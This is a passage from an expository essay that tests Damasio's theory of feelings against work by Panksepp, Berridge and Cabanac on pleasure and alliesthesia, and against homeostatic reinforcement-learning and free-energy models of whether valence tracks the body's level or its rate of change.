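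Damasio doesn't need to go as far as Solms. Ing and colleagues describe his 2021 position as closer to mainstream neurology because he holds that the cortex produces images of the world, and that the insula, cingulate, brainstem and the body's own signalling all help produce feelings. They say cortical theorists already agree that consciousness needs the brainstem, and dispute only whether the brainstem is enough. The lesion evidence supports Damasio's claim about what feelings normally involve quite well, but his claim about where they begin is harder to defend.

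### Panksepp's action circuits

In Damasio's account, the feeling of fear depends on the brain's map of the body's response to danger. Panksepp thought the feeling came earlier. He argued that activity in the circuit that organises an animal's flight is itself experienced as fear, whether or not the brain has mapped the body's response.

Jaak Panksepp described seven emotional systems shared by mammals, and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. Many of their pathways pass through the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey. An electric current in the right place can make an animal attack, flee or give distress calls. Animals also learn to switch some of these currents on and others off, which suggests that the stimulation does more than move their muscles.

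If an animal switches off a current to its brain, that is fairly good evidence that the current is unpleasant, but switching a current on is weaker evidence that it is pleasant. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued that the brain has separate systems for "wanting" a reward and "liking" it, so a rat might press a lever thousands of times for stimulation that it doesn't enjoy.

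A case reported in 1999 by the French neurologist Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues comes closer to a test in people. While adjusting an electrode in a woman with Parkinson's disease, they stimulated her substantia nigra, a midbrain region involved in movement. Within seconds her face looked profoundly sad, and she began to cry and say that she was worthless and did not want to live. She had no history of depression. The sadness disappeared less than 90 seconds after they turned the current off.

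Panksepp's theory offers a simple explanation, that the current activated a circuit for despair. Damasio instead infers that the current started an action programme and the feeling followed, because the woman looked sad before she spoke of sadness. But describing a feeling takes longer than frowning, so this order is weak evidence that the face or body caused the feeling.

This dispute calls into question the first of Damasio's four claims, that the content of a feeling is a state of the body. If Panksepp is right, anger is at least partly an experience of being about to strike, and the hot face and pounding heart only accompany it. James's thought experiment left the same possibility open. Solms writes that Damasio has partly accepted Panksepp's view, so that feelings also register instinctive brain states such as attachment, rage and play. Yet Singer and Damasio's definition of feelings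 still covers only the body's internal state. That excludes the state of a brain system for play, which can influence the body but isn't a condition of the viscera or the blood.

Stimulating or damaging the periaqueductal grey can't show which of these theories is right, because the region both receives signals about the body and organises action, and either intervention affects both functions. The substantia nigra offers a better test because, according to Damasio and Carvalho, it does not appear to contain an organised map of the body.

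### Pleasure in regions without body maps

Berridge's work on "liking" raises a similar problem for pleasure. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues injected tiny amounts of opioid drugs into rats' brains and counted these reactions. In a site of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower forebrain, the drug made rats lick their lips considerably more in response to the same sugar solution. In much of the surrounding tissue, it made them eat more without increasing their "liking". Berridge's group found another such site in the nearby ventral pallidum, where damage can make rats respond to sugar as though it were disgusting.

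The injection doesn't make the sugar sweeter or increase the rat's need for energy. If it makes the taste more pleasant, the pleasure depends on activity in a region where Damasio and Carvalho find no map of the body.

They answer that the nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum and amygdala adjust valence and start behaviour. In their account, these regions change the state of the body, and the feeling arises only when regions that map the body register that change. If they are right, the drug should alter activity in the parabrachial nucleus or the insula, either through the body or by the as-if route, and blocking that activity should abolish the extra pleasure. If the pleasure survived, body maps could not be its source.

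Damasio and Carvalho partly assume what they need to show. They reason that feelings probably arise from body maps, so researchers should look for feelings in regions that have such maps. This is a sensible way to choose where to look, but because they favoured regions with maps from the start, the presence of maps in all of those regions is no evidence for the theory. Berridge's group has also found "liking" sites in the parabrachial nucleus and the insula, which have body maps, so regions with and without maps seem to work together in pleasure.

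A defender of Damasio could fairly object that lip-licking is behaviour, not feeling. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks partly for this reason, and rats still lick their lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. But the same objection applies to the smiles of children with hydranencephaly. If Damasio treats those smiles as good evidence for the brainstem's role in feeling, he can't dismiss lip-licking as evidence for the role of the nucleus accumbens just because it is a facial expression.

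He could make the weaker claim that body maps supply what a feeling is about, while other regions help to make it pleasant or unpleasant. A thirsty person's dry mouth would still be an experience of the body, so his first claim would still hold for feelings like thirst. His second claim, that valence shows how well regulation is going, would be harder to defend. If a separate system adds the valence, the map doesn't guarantee that what feels good is good for the body. That would depend on how closely the separate system follows the body's needs.

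## Does pleasantness track what the body needs?

Pleasantness tracks the body's needs closely in some experiments. The physiologist Michel Cabanac noticed that the same warm water or sweet smell could please or displease a person depending on the state of their body. In 1971 he named this change in pleasantness *alliesthesia*, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". Alliesthesia is the most direct evidence for Damasio's second claim, that the valence of a feeling shows whether regulation is going well.

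### Cool water and orange syrup

In Cabanac's thermal experiments, volunteers sat in a bath that raised or lowered their core body temperature. They then put one hand in water at various temperatures and rated how pleasant it felt. Overheated people found cool water pleasant and warm water unpleasant, and chilled people found the reverse.

In his chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain* (Kringelbach and Berridge, 2010), Cabanac points out how useful these preferences are. An overheated person who dips one hand in stirred water at 20 °C can lose up to 70 watts through it, about as much heat as the whole body produces at rest. He also reports that the equations for preferred skin temperature look very similar to those for sweating and extra heat production. Preference and sweating therefore seem to depend on the same quantity, the difference between the set point and the core temperature.

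Something similar happens in mice when researchers activate neurons directly. *Altered thermal preference by preoptic estrogen receptor alpha neurons in postpartum females* describes warmth-sensitive neurons in the preoptic area, a brain region that helps regulate body temperature. Activating them has a positive valence only when the mouse's surroundings are cooler than its comfortable range.

Cabanac found the same kind of change with food. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* (Shanahan and Kahnt, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who had fasted smelled orange syrup repeatedly for an hour and kept rating it as pleasant. When the same people first drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over the hour. The comparison shows that they had not simply grown tired of the smell.

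The glucose had a similar effect when it went straight into the stomach through a tube, so people didn't need to taste it. The effect also depended on the solution's concentration, which suggests that part of the signal comes from the gut, before the body has used much of the sugar. The ratings may therefore track an early sign that energy is on its way rather than the body's energy supply.

Meals make food smells less pleasant but have little effect on other smells. Cabanac's group found that eating lowered ratings of cheese and fish but not of lavender or bleach. In taste studies reviewed by Bedard (1989), hunger changed how pleasant people found a taste but not how strong. With smell, however, eating may change what people perceive as well as how much they enjoy it. Shanahan and Kahnt had people sniff mixtures of cedar and cinnamon bun and say which smell was dominant. After a meal of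 cinnamon buns, the mixture had to contain more of the bun smell before they called it dominant.

Longer fasts also make food more pleasant, though the effect on liking is modest. Cameron, Goldfield and colleagues (2014), in *Fasting for 24 Hours Heightens Reward from Food and Food-Related Cues*, tested 15 people twice, once after breakfast and once after nearly 24 hours without food. The participants rated each food on a 150-millimetre line:

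| Food | Rating after breakfast | Rating after fasting |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite snack | 120.5 | 135.1 |
| Favourite fruit | 112.3 | 130.9 |
| First slice of pizza | 107.9 | 119.6 |
| Second slice of pizza | 95.6 | 118.6 |

People who had eaten breakfast enjoyed the second slice of pizza clearly less than the first, while people who had fasted enjoyed it almost as much. Overall, fasting raised measured hunger by 69 per cent but measured enjoyment by only 15 per cent. The participants knew whether they had fasted, and may have expected pizza to taste better when they were hungry. Cameron and colleagues add that giving people small snacks before a meal, the usual way to study how hunger affects enjoyment, does not reliably change how good food tastes.

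Cabanac thought body weight mattered too. After volunteers lost weight by dieting, drinking glucose no longer made sweet things less pleasant to them. The usual effect returned when they regained the weight. This fits the idea that a body below its normal weight still has a use for sugar after a sweet drink. But as Shanahan and Kahnt note, the volunteers were the experimenters, so the result is only suggestive.

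### Why fever matters

Two explanations fit the bath experiments equally well. Pleasure might depend on how far core temperature is either from its normal value or from the value the body is currently regulating towards. These two values are nearly the same in a healthy person but differ during fever.

During an infection, immune signals lead the brain to produce prostaglandin E2, which changes the activity of temperature-sensitive neurons. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* explains that the set point for body temperature might then rise from 37 to 39 °C. A body at 37 °C is now 2 °C below the set point, so the patient shivers and looks for blankets, and the blood vessels in their skin narrow.

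If pleasure follows the set point, the same core temperature should make different things pleasant at different times. Suppose that someone's core is at 38 °C on three occasions:

| Situation | Set point | Set point minus core | What should feel good |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exercise | 37 °C | −1 °C | Coolness |
| Fever rising | 39 °C | +1 °C | Warmth |
| Fever breaking | 37 °C | −1 °C | Coolness |

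This matches what people with fevers usually do. They pile on blankets while their temperature is rising and throw them off when the fever breaks, although their temperature is above normal both times.

Physiologists have disagreed about whether fever moves the set point. In *Thermoregulation during fever*, Mitchell, Snellen and Atkins (1970) proposed that it changes the regulator's gain, or how strongly the regulator responds to a given deviation. Cabanac defended the moving set point in *Adjustable set point*. A simple drop in gain can't explain why feverish people want blankets, because someone at 38 °C with a set point of 37 °C would still want to cool down, only less urgently. But if fever changed the sensitivity of warm-sensing and cold-sensing neurons by different amounts, the temperature at which their effects balance could also move, which is all Cabanac's argument about pleasure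 requires.

The daily rhythm of body temperature should provide a milder test. Core temperature falls by about 1 °C at night, partly because the body starts sweating and widening its skin blood vessels at a lower temperature. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* (Vellei, Pigliautile and Pisello, 2023) reports that in some studies people preferred warmer rooms in the late afternoon, when their core temperature was approaching its peak. This preference would be expected if the set point were rising, but at least four other studies contradict the finding. Few of the experiments recorded the lighting, which affects the rhythm.

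Fever supports Damasio's claim in that pleasantness depends on how the body is being regulated, not simply on its temperature. But it also complicates the claim, because a patient whose set point had risen dangerously high would presumably still enjoy a blanket. Pleasure seems to follow the body's current set point, which is usually but not always good for the organism. Feverish people also feel ill while they enjoy the blanket, so the pleasantness of one stimulus can differ from how the person feels overall.

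### Pleasure as a common currency

People and other animals often have several needs that they can't satisfy at once. A hungry animal, for example, may have to choose between eating and hiding from a predator. In 1975 the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that the brain must compare different motives on a single scale to rank them. Cabanac (1992) proposed in *Pleasure the common currency* that this scale is pleasure.

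In his scheme, people add up the pleasures and displeasures of their options and choose the highest total. Suppose that one activity would raise someone's pleasure from *a* to *A*, while another that has to go with it would lower their pleasure from *B* to *b*. They will do both if

A + b > a + B,

or equivalently, if A − a > B − b. The gain from the first activity has to exceed the loss from the second. Someone may therefore walk through freezing rain to a good restaurant but not to a mediocre one.

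*The place of Behavior in Physiology* describes an experiment by Cabanac and Jacques Leblanc on the conflict between tiredness and cold. A volunteer walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour in one-hour sessions. In some sessions, the experimenters set the room's temperature and the volunteer chose the treadmill's slope. In others, the experimenters set the slope and the volunteer chose the temperature.

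Walking uphill is tiring but generates heat. The volunteer did more uphill work when the room was colder, and the combinations of slope and temperature were much the same whichever of the two the volunteer controlled. The volunteer therefore seems to have traded one discomfort against the other in a consistent way. These choices also suited the body well, because they limited the rise in heart rate and core temperature.

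A machine could make the same trade-off by giving numerical weights to heat and effort, without enjoying anything, so the trade-off doesn't show that pleasure was the scale used to compare them. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people also rated their feelings. In one, Cabanac paid people to endure pain and had them rate separately how pleasant the money was and how unpleasant the pain was. They stopped when the pain rating exceeded the money rating. He found similar trade-offs between thermal discomfort and the fun of a video game.

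The evidence from animals is weaker, because Cabanac measures their pleasure by their choices. If pleasure is whatever an animal chooses, the claim that animals maximise pleasure is true by definition. Cabanac also cites research by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which sugar and electrical brain stimulation activated the same area of a rat's brain, which supports the idea of a common scale for rewards. But given Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking", the scale might measure only wanting.

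### Pleasure when the need has not changed

A cool breeze on the neck can feel pleasant to someone whose core temperature is normal. Researchers who study thermal comfort distinguish two versions of this effect, neither of which requires a change in core temperature. In *temporal* alliesthesia, the pleasure comes from a change in skin temperature over time, as when a chilled patch of skin warms up. In *spatial* alliesthesia, it comes from a contrast between parts of the body, such as warm hands when the rest of the body is cool.

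Vellei and colleagues studied the temporal version by keeping 14 people in a room that was neither warm nor cool for the body as a whole and aiming a fan at the back of each person's neck. They switched the fan on and off in four cycles intended to alternate displeasure and pleasure, and asked for ratings every minute as the skin cooled and rewarmed. During rewarming, people's sense of warmth increased more in the evening than in the afternoon, although different people took part at the two times.

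A defender of Cabanac could say that skin temperature gives early warning of a change in core temperature, so responding to it is useful even when the core is stable. That may explain why people evolved to enjoy a breeze. But it also means that a breeze can feel pleasant when the core is neither too hot nor too cold.

Food is a clearer example. In one study that Shanahan and Kahnt review, people rated the smells of banana, satsuma, fish, chicken and rosewater before and after eating as much banana or chicken as they liked. Afterwards, only the food they had eaten smelled less pleasant. This is *sensory-specific satiety*, and it helps to explain why people who can't face more of the main course still want pudding. Similarly, Cameron and colleagues found that after the pizza lunch in their study, savoury foods became less appealing to people who had fasted, while sweet foods stayed highly appealing.

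A meal of bananas made bananas smell less pleasant but not chicken, so pleasantness doesn't simply track the need for energy. The drop might still help people get a balanced diet, since boredom with one food encourages them to try others. But in the same study, the smell of a food also became less pleasant, though by a smaller amount, when people chewed it without swallowing or merely smelled it for five minutes. Smelling a banana supplies no potassium or sugar, so this drop can't have reflected a change in what they needed.

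Together with the tube experiment, this result suggests that at least two processes change how pleasant food is. Glucose can make food less pleasant without reaching the mouth, and a smell can do so without any food reaching the stomach, but only the effect of glucose looks much like a report on the body's internal state.

Cabanac originally expected alliesthesia only for stimuli that could affect the internal milieu, such as warmth and food, and not for sights and sounds. By 2010 he thought that all sensations could probably show it. *Sensory pleasure* (1979) had already included cases in which a neutral stimulus becomes pleasant because the animal associates it with a reward. Applying the term this widely weakens its link with bodily need. For example, a song may become less pleasant after ten hearings without any change in the listener's blood.

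### Eating more without enjoying it more

A bodily signal can also change behaviour without changing pleasure. For *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating*, researchers implanted rats with a device that could cool or heat the hypothalamus, which helps regulate both temperature and appetite. Cooling it made the rats eat. Neither cooling nor heating changed the rats' facial reactions to tastes, even in those that ate during cooling.

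If animals rank their needs by pleasure, as Cabanac's idea of a common currency holds, a signal that makes them eat should do so by making food more pleasant. The facial reactions suggest that the cooling increased "wanting" without changing "liking", though cooling one part of the brain is not the same as being cold. The rats might also have felt some relief from eating that their faces didn't show. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory.

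In humans, too, desire and enjoyment can change by different amounts. *Alliesthesia is greater for odors of fatty foods than of non-fat foods* compared how pleasant people found food smells with how much the smells made them want to eat. A meal reduced both, but it reduced desire more. Desire also fell more for fatty foods than for non-fat foods, while pleasantness fell about equally for both. Desire therefore tracked the food's energy content better than pleasantness did.

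Cameron and colleagues found a larger gap between pleasantness and effort. After a fast, people enjoyed their favourite fruit more than usual but pressed a button less often to earn it, because they put more of their effort into earning snacks. A food can therefore become more pleasant without making people work harder for it. But the task made people choose between fruit and snacks, so the result doesn't mean that they wanted fruit less in general.

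### A sudden taste for salt

A bodily need can change what an animal finds attractive. Rats normally gape at very salty water, but when they are short of sodium, they lick their lips at it.

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that the change can extend to a cue for salt before the rat has tasted salt in its new state. They taught rats to expect a squirt of intensely salty water when a metal lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to produce a state of sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although no salt came with it.

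The rats could not have learned from experience that salt would relieve the shortage. Their brains must have combined what they had learned about the lever with the new state of their bodies. This supports Cabanac's view that the value of a stimulus depends on present need, and shows that this value can change immediately.

But Robinson and Berridge measured the rats' approach to the lever, which is evidence of wanting. The lip-licking at the taste of salt is better evidence of pleasure. A rat might be drawn to the lever before it enjoys anything, just as the rats with a cooled hypothalamus ate more without seeming to like the food more.

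### Does the pleasure tell us about the need?

Damasio's first claim, that the content of a feeling is a state of the body, requires more than a link between need and pleasure. But a hungry person who enjoys the smell of orange syrup seems to experience the syrup as pleasant, rather than experiencing their energy supply.

Hunger could change how pleasant the smell of orange is without being part of what the person perceives. Similarly, a candle looks bright to someone whose eyes have adjusted to the dark and faint to someone who has just come in from the sun. How bright it looks depends on the state of the retina, but the person sees the candle and not their retina.

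Cabanac raised a version of this problem in 1971. The brain contains its own temperature sensors, and he asked whether stimulating them would produce a sensation of its own or only change how things felt on the skin. He thought only experiments on people could settle the question. The ratings of water on a hand don't settle it, because the volunteers were always rating something that touched their skin.

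The thermal results come closer to supporting Damasio's view than the orange syrup results do, because warmth on the skin is at least a condition of the body. But cool water feels pleasant on an overheated person's hand because their core is too hot, and feeling a cool hand is not the same as feeling a hot core.

Damasio could reply, as he and Carvalho do about pleasant sights, that the pleasure is the feeling of the body's response, perhaps a watering mouth and a stomach preparing for food. Alliesthesia fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the brain using signals about need to adjust the value of a smell directly. As with Berridge's opioid injections, researchers would have to block the body's response, or the brain's map of it, to distinguish these explanations.

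Hunger and thirst are better candidates for perceptions of need, because people can feel them when no food or water is present. These feelings can also change separately from the pleasantness of a particular stimulus. Smelling a banana for five minutes can make its smell less pleasant without filling an empty stomach. Cabanac's experiments therefore support the part of Damasio's second claim that links valence to regulation, at least for warmth and food, but give little support to his first claim.

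## Is valence about where the body is or which way it is moving?

Someone recovering from pneumonia may be in worse condition than someone whose food poisoning is just beginning, but the first person is improving while the second is getting worse. Damasio's claim that valence shows how well regulation is going doesn't settle which of them should feel better at that moment. Researchers who put the idea into equations have to choose, and several have tied reward or valence to the change in an organism's condition rather than to the condition itself.

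### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns from reward. They describe the body's state as a list of regulated variables, such as temperature and blood glucose. Drive, D, measures how far these variables are from their set points:

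D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants. The reward from an outcome, such as a drink, is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin choose constants for which n > m > 1. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single variable is its deviation squared. A dose of 2 units then has these effects:

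| Deficit before the dose | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a very thirsty animal, less rewarding to a slightly thirsty one, and punishing to one that has had enough. This resembles the pattern in Cabanac's ratings. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance would not produce this pattern, because a dose of 2 would give a reward of 2 whether the deficit was 6 or 3. Euclidean distance is the case m = n = 2. The paper's text gives it as m = n = 1, but those values produce the sum of the deviations.

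A second need makes the drink less rewarding. Suppose the animal with a water deficit of 6 also has a food deficit of 6, which the drink does not relieve. Drive falls from √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, to √(4⁴ + 6⁴), or about 39.4, so the reward is about 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

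The formula also implies risk aversion. At a deficit of 6, a guaranteed dose of 2 gives a reward of 20, while an even chance of a dose of 4 or nothing gives an average reward of only 16.

The model simplifies by treating a deviation above the set point as exactly as bad as an equal one below it. Low blood sugar, for instance, becomes dangerous much sooner than high blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin also leave out social rewards and novelty, because the theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. Damasio's wider definition of homeostasis includes love, which has no obvious set point.

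### Rewarding change keeps the level low

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if an animal discounts future rewards, maximising reward and minimising deviation select the same behaviour. Discounting means giving later rewards less weight. In their proof, each step into the future multiplies the weight by γ, a number below 1. For any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive,

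where D₀ is the drive at the start. Since D₀ is fixed, the path with the most reward must be the one with the least drive.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an animal starts with a deficit of 6. On a direct route, its deficit falls from 6 to 4 to 0, and its total reward is 20 + 0.9 × 16 = 34.4. On a detour, its deficit rises from 6 to 8, then falls to 4 and 0, and its total reward is −28 + 0.9 × 48 + 0.81 × 16, or about 28.2. Without discounting, both routes give a total of 36, because the reward the animal loses as its deficit rises to 8 is regained as the deficit falls back to 6, so the animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour.

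The theorem makes it harder to infer feelings from behaviour. If both discount the future, an animal that suffers in proportion to its present drive will choose the same paths to the set point as one that enjoys each fall in drive. We therefore can't tell from their choices whether an animal feels its level of drive or the direction in which that level is changing.

### Valence as falling surprise

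Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, made the rate of change a definition of valence itself. Their measure is free energy, F, which indicates how badly the brain's model of the world fits the signals it receives. More exactly, free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which is high when the model considers a signal improbable. Valence is how fast free energy is falling:

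valence = −dF/dt

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that drive, as they define it, is equivalent to surprise about the body's state. Evolution has made states near the set point common and distant ones rare, so an animal far from its set point is in an improbable state for its species. On this interpretation, a drink reduces both drive and surprise in a thirsty animal.

Joffily and Coricelli distinguish several emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down:

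| Free energy | Change speeding up | Change slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Hope | Happiness |
| Rising | Fear | Unhappiness |

Relief comes when free energy stops rising and begins to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and begins to rise. Valence is neutral when free energy is constant, however high the surprise is.

In their model, negative valence also suggests that the world has changed, so the agent should learn faster from new evidence. They simulated an agent that estimated how often a slot machine paid out while the odds changed. A version that ignored valence settled on an estimate of 50 per cent and missed the changes. A version that used valence to adjust its learning rate tracked the changes well.

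This account applies to all prediction errors, not only those about the body. A person who gets a joke reduces a prediction error and should feel pleasure, whether or not their bodily state has improved. In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys (2017) explicitly distinguishes this account from theories that treat emotion as perception of the body. He thinks bodily arousal matters to emotion, but that emotion's fundamental cause is how prediction errors change over time.

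In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the term "affective charge" for changes in an agent's confidence in its own model of how to act. The agent uses this charge to update an estimate of its own valence, which then influences how confidently it acts. They tested the scheme by simulating an agent that had to learn one context in a T-shaped maze and then cope with its reversal. Because the agent keeps its valence estimate between updates, the model contains something like a level as well as a rate.

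### Balduzzi's distance from the end

A set point needs a justification, and physiologists dispute whether some variables have set points. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) replaces the set point with a set of states that every living thing has to avoid, in which it can no longer respond to anything. Balduzzi calls these states, which roughly correspond to death, the terminal set.

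His measure of responsiveness is a Jacobian, J, a table of numbers that give how much each of the system's actions would change if one of its internal parameters changed slightly. "Actions" include the firing of neurons. The overall size of the table, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ is the logarithm of that size. When responsiveness approaches zero, λ falls towards minus infinity. Valence is the rate at which signals from inside the system move λ:

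v = Σ (∂λ/∂uₖ)(duₖ/dt)

Each uₖ is an internal signal, such as the activity of a pain receptor, a hormone level or a forecast of the energy supply. Moving away from the terminal set feels good, moving towards it feels bad, and the faster the movement, the stronger the feeling.

In Balduzzi's simplest model of a body, an energy reserve E multiplies all activity by E/(E + E₀). If E₀ is 1, a meal worth 1 unit raises λ by about 1.75 when the reserve is 0.1, by 0.29 when it is 1, and by less than 0.01 when it is 10. Food therefore matters most to the hungry, even though the model has no set point. But a meal never becomes bad in this model, so the model explains why food becomes less appealing as the reserve fills but not why overeating can be sickening. The general definition can handle variables that are dangerous when too high or too low, such as temperature.

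In Balduzzi's hypothesis, only changes that pass through internal signals count as felt. A general anaesthetic greatly reduces responsiveness, but it does so directly, bypassing those signals, so he predicts no distress. When he cut a simulated body off from its food supply, valence became negative as the reserve fell. When he also froze the signal that tracked the reserve, the reserve fell just as far but valence stayed at zero. As he acknowledges, this result follows from his definitions, so it illustrates the hypothesis rather than testing it.

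His simulations of injury are more informative, because the body had to learn how strongly to respond. When Balduzzi trained it to preserve its energy and tissue, it learned to rest after an injury. The more energy the repair required, the more it rested and the more negative its valence became. When he trained it to maximise λ, it became more active after an injury. Its valence was positive at first, but then its reserve collapsed. A creature that pursued good feeling directly could therefore destroy the condition that good feeling normally indicates.

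Falling asleep is an awkward case for this account. Signals from inside the body help to lower responsiveness, yet drifting off after a long day is usually pleasant. Balduzzi could deny that sleepiness is an internal signal of the relevant kind, but sleepiness seems to reflect the body's needs about as well as hunger does.

### The trouble with steady states

Balduzzi accepts that a system holding steady has a valence of about zero "wherever it is". But people can have the same back pain for months, feel ill throughout a long infection, or sit contentedly for an hour while nothing much improves.

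Suppose a toothache begins on Monday, stays the same all week and stops on Friday. On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, the total valence over any period is the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end. If free energy returns to its original value, Friday's relief exactly cancels Monday's misery and the days between add nothing to the total, a result few people with toothache would accept.

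Balduzzi replies that lasting pain involves lasting movement. He points out that weak continuous pain tends to fade, while stronger pain often intensifies because the pain pathway becomes more sensitive. He also allows that an unfelt process may cancel the felt one, so overall responsiveness needn't keep falling. He says that pain that persists while its signals stay constant would count against his view.

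This reply may work for an hour of pain, but it's hard to extend to years. If a pain kept feeling as bad as losing 1 per cent of one's responsiveness every minute, its signals would cut responsiveness to less than a millionth of its starting level within a day. Some unfelt process would have to raise it by the same factor every day. Nerve signals can't keep growing without limit, so a pain that stays equally bad for years is strong evidence against a pure rate account.

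Damasio's texts mostly tie valence to where the body is rather than which way it is moving. Singer and Damasio describe a feeling of illness that lasts as long as the infection, and they treat well-being as a positive deviation from balance, not movement towards it. Contentment is a stronger objection to accounts that tie valence to the rate of change than the quiet "feelings of life/existence" are, because contentment is pleasant by definition and those feelings may be close to neutral.

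A pure level account also has difficulties. If valence were simply −D, nothing could feel better than neutral, because drive (D) is never below zero. The first mouthful of water could make a parched person less miserable but not delighted. Well-being would be only the absence of trouble, which is not how Damasio describes it.

### Possible repairs

One repair is to compare the rate of change with the rate a person expects. Van de Cruys suggests that people form expectations about how quickly their prediction errors will shrink. A patient who expects to get better every week and doesn't could then feel bad even though their condition is stable. But someone who has had arthritis for twenty years may have stopped expecting any improvement, and their joints still hurt. Contentment is even harder to explain, since a contented person would have to keep wrongly expecting to get worse.

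*How mood tunes prediction* proposes something similar for people's general sense of how their day is going, which it traces to expectations about how free energy will change. This fits optimism and dread well, but it doesn't explain why a patient who is sure of recovering by the weekend can still feel wretched today.

Another repair is to add a separate quantity that changes slowly. Joffily and Coricelli include a constant in their model that they call mood, which makes the agent more or less confident whatever its current valence. But they set its value by hand rather than deriving it from the state of the body. For Damasio's purposes, a lasting infection would have to lower this quantity and good health would have to raise it, so it would in effect measure the body's level.

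*Metacognitive Feelings* treats theories about sensing the body and theories about changing prediction errors as complementary, with the second kind explaining valence. Damasio could adopt this division and say that the body map determines what a feeling is about, while the rate of change determines how good or bad it is. But a constant toothache is unpleasant even though it isn't changing, so the body's current state must also contribute to valence.

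The most promising repair is to let both contribute:

valence = c − aD − b(dD/dt)

Here a and b are the weights of level and change, and c allows a healthy, stable body to feel good. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, an animal at a deficit of 6 has a valence of −36. While it takes a drink that reduces the deficit to 4, its valence is −16 + 20 = 4, and afterwards it settles at −16. Drinking is pleasant, and the remaining thirst is less unpleasant than before. Under this formula, a constant toothache also stays bad all week. However, the three adjustable numbers could fit almost any set of ratings unless researchers estimated them in one experiment and used them to predict the results of another.

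### A reward need not be a feeling

The two quantities may also have different functions. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward is a learning signal that makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever reduced its drive. Their theorem shows why a change in drive is a good learning signal, but it doesn't imply that the animal feels the change, or that it feels nothing else.

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, give level and change separate names. The "desirability" of a bodily state depends on how far it is from the desired state, while the "utility" of an action is the change in desirability that it brings. They argue that dopamine neurons report utility minus expected utility. In the experiment they model, by Cone and colleagues, these neurons responded to a cue for salt only in animals that had learned the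 cue while short of sodium and were short of it again during the test. The teaching signal evidently depends on need, but as Berridge's work on "wanting" and "liking" suggests, a dopamine signal need not be a pleasure.

Simulated animals can learn what to do from changes in their nutritional state and use their current nutrient levels to decide when to do it. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained four-legged virtual animals to find two kinds of food. The main reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the nutritional set point, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. The network that moved the legs received the current levels of the two nutrients and information about the limbs and surroundings, but not the reward. After training, the researchers froze the network, and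 the animals kept foraging.

If something similar is true of living animals, hunger and malaise could reflect the body's current state, even though learning depends on changes in that state. The pleasure of a particular drink or a cool breeze would then be closer to a sign that the body's state is improving. This is consistent with how a feverish patient can feel ill and enjoy a blanket at the same time. It would also mean that Damasio's second claim, about valence and regulation, covers two relationships that need separate evidence.

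Thirst could help to separate the two accounts. In the salt-infusion trials that Hughes and colleagues pooled, thirst rose linearly with the concentration of the blood, which seems to fit a level account. It also fits a rate account if concentration rises steadily and drive is the square of the deviation, because the rate at which drive grows then rises linearly too. Experimenters could raise the concentration, hold it constant for an hour and ask people how unpleasant their thirst was. A pure rate account predicts that the unpleasantness would vanish soon after the concentration stopped rising, whereas a level account predicts that it would last.

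## Do feelings report the present state or a predicted one?

A thirsty person who drinks a glass of water feels better within minutes, before their blood has started to become less concentrated. The relief seems to depend on the effect the water will soon have, since it doesn't reflect the blood's current concentration or its rate of change. Some physiologists think the body regulates itself mostly by prediction, and some theorists of emotion think feelings are predictions too.

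### Sterling's objection to constancy

In 1988 the neuroscientist Peter Sterling and his colleague Joseph Eyer introduced the word "allostasis", meaning stability through change, for regulation that alters bodily variables in advance to meet an expected demand. They wanted to explain high blood pressure. They argued that many patients had chronically high pressure because their lives demanded constant vigilance and their brains had learned to keep the pressure high in readiness. The heart, blood vessels and kidneys then adapted to the high pressure, which made it harder to lower. On this account nothing in these patients was faulty to begin with, whereas the textbook view attributes chronically high pressure to a fault in the reflexes that keep blood pressure at a set point.

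Sterling often illustrates allostasis with a recording of one adult's blood pressure over 24 hours. The pressure fell while the person dozed in a lecture and jumped when someone jabbed them with a pin. It reached about 170/90 during sex and fell to about 70/40 in sleep. Each pressure roughly suited what the person was doing. If the body was instead defending a single value, it missed that value for most of the day.

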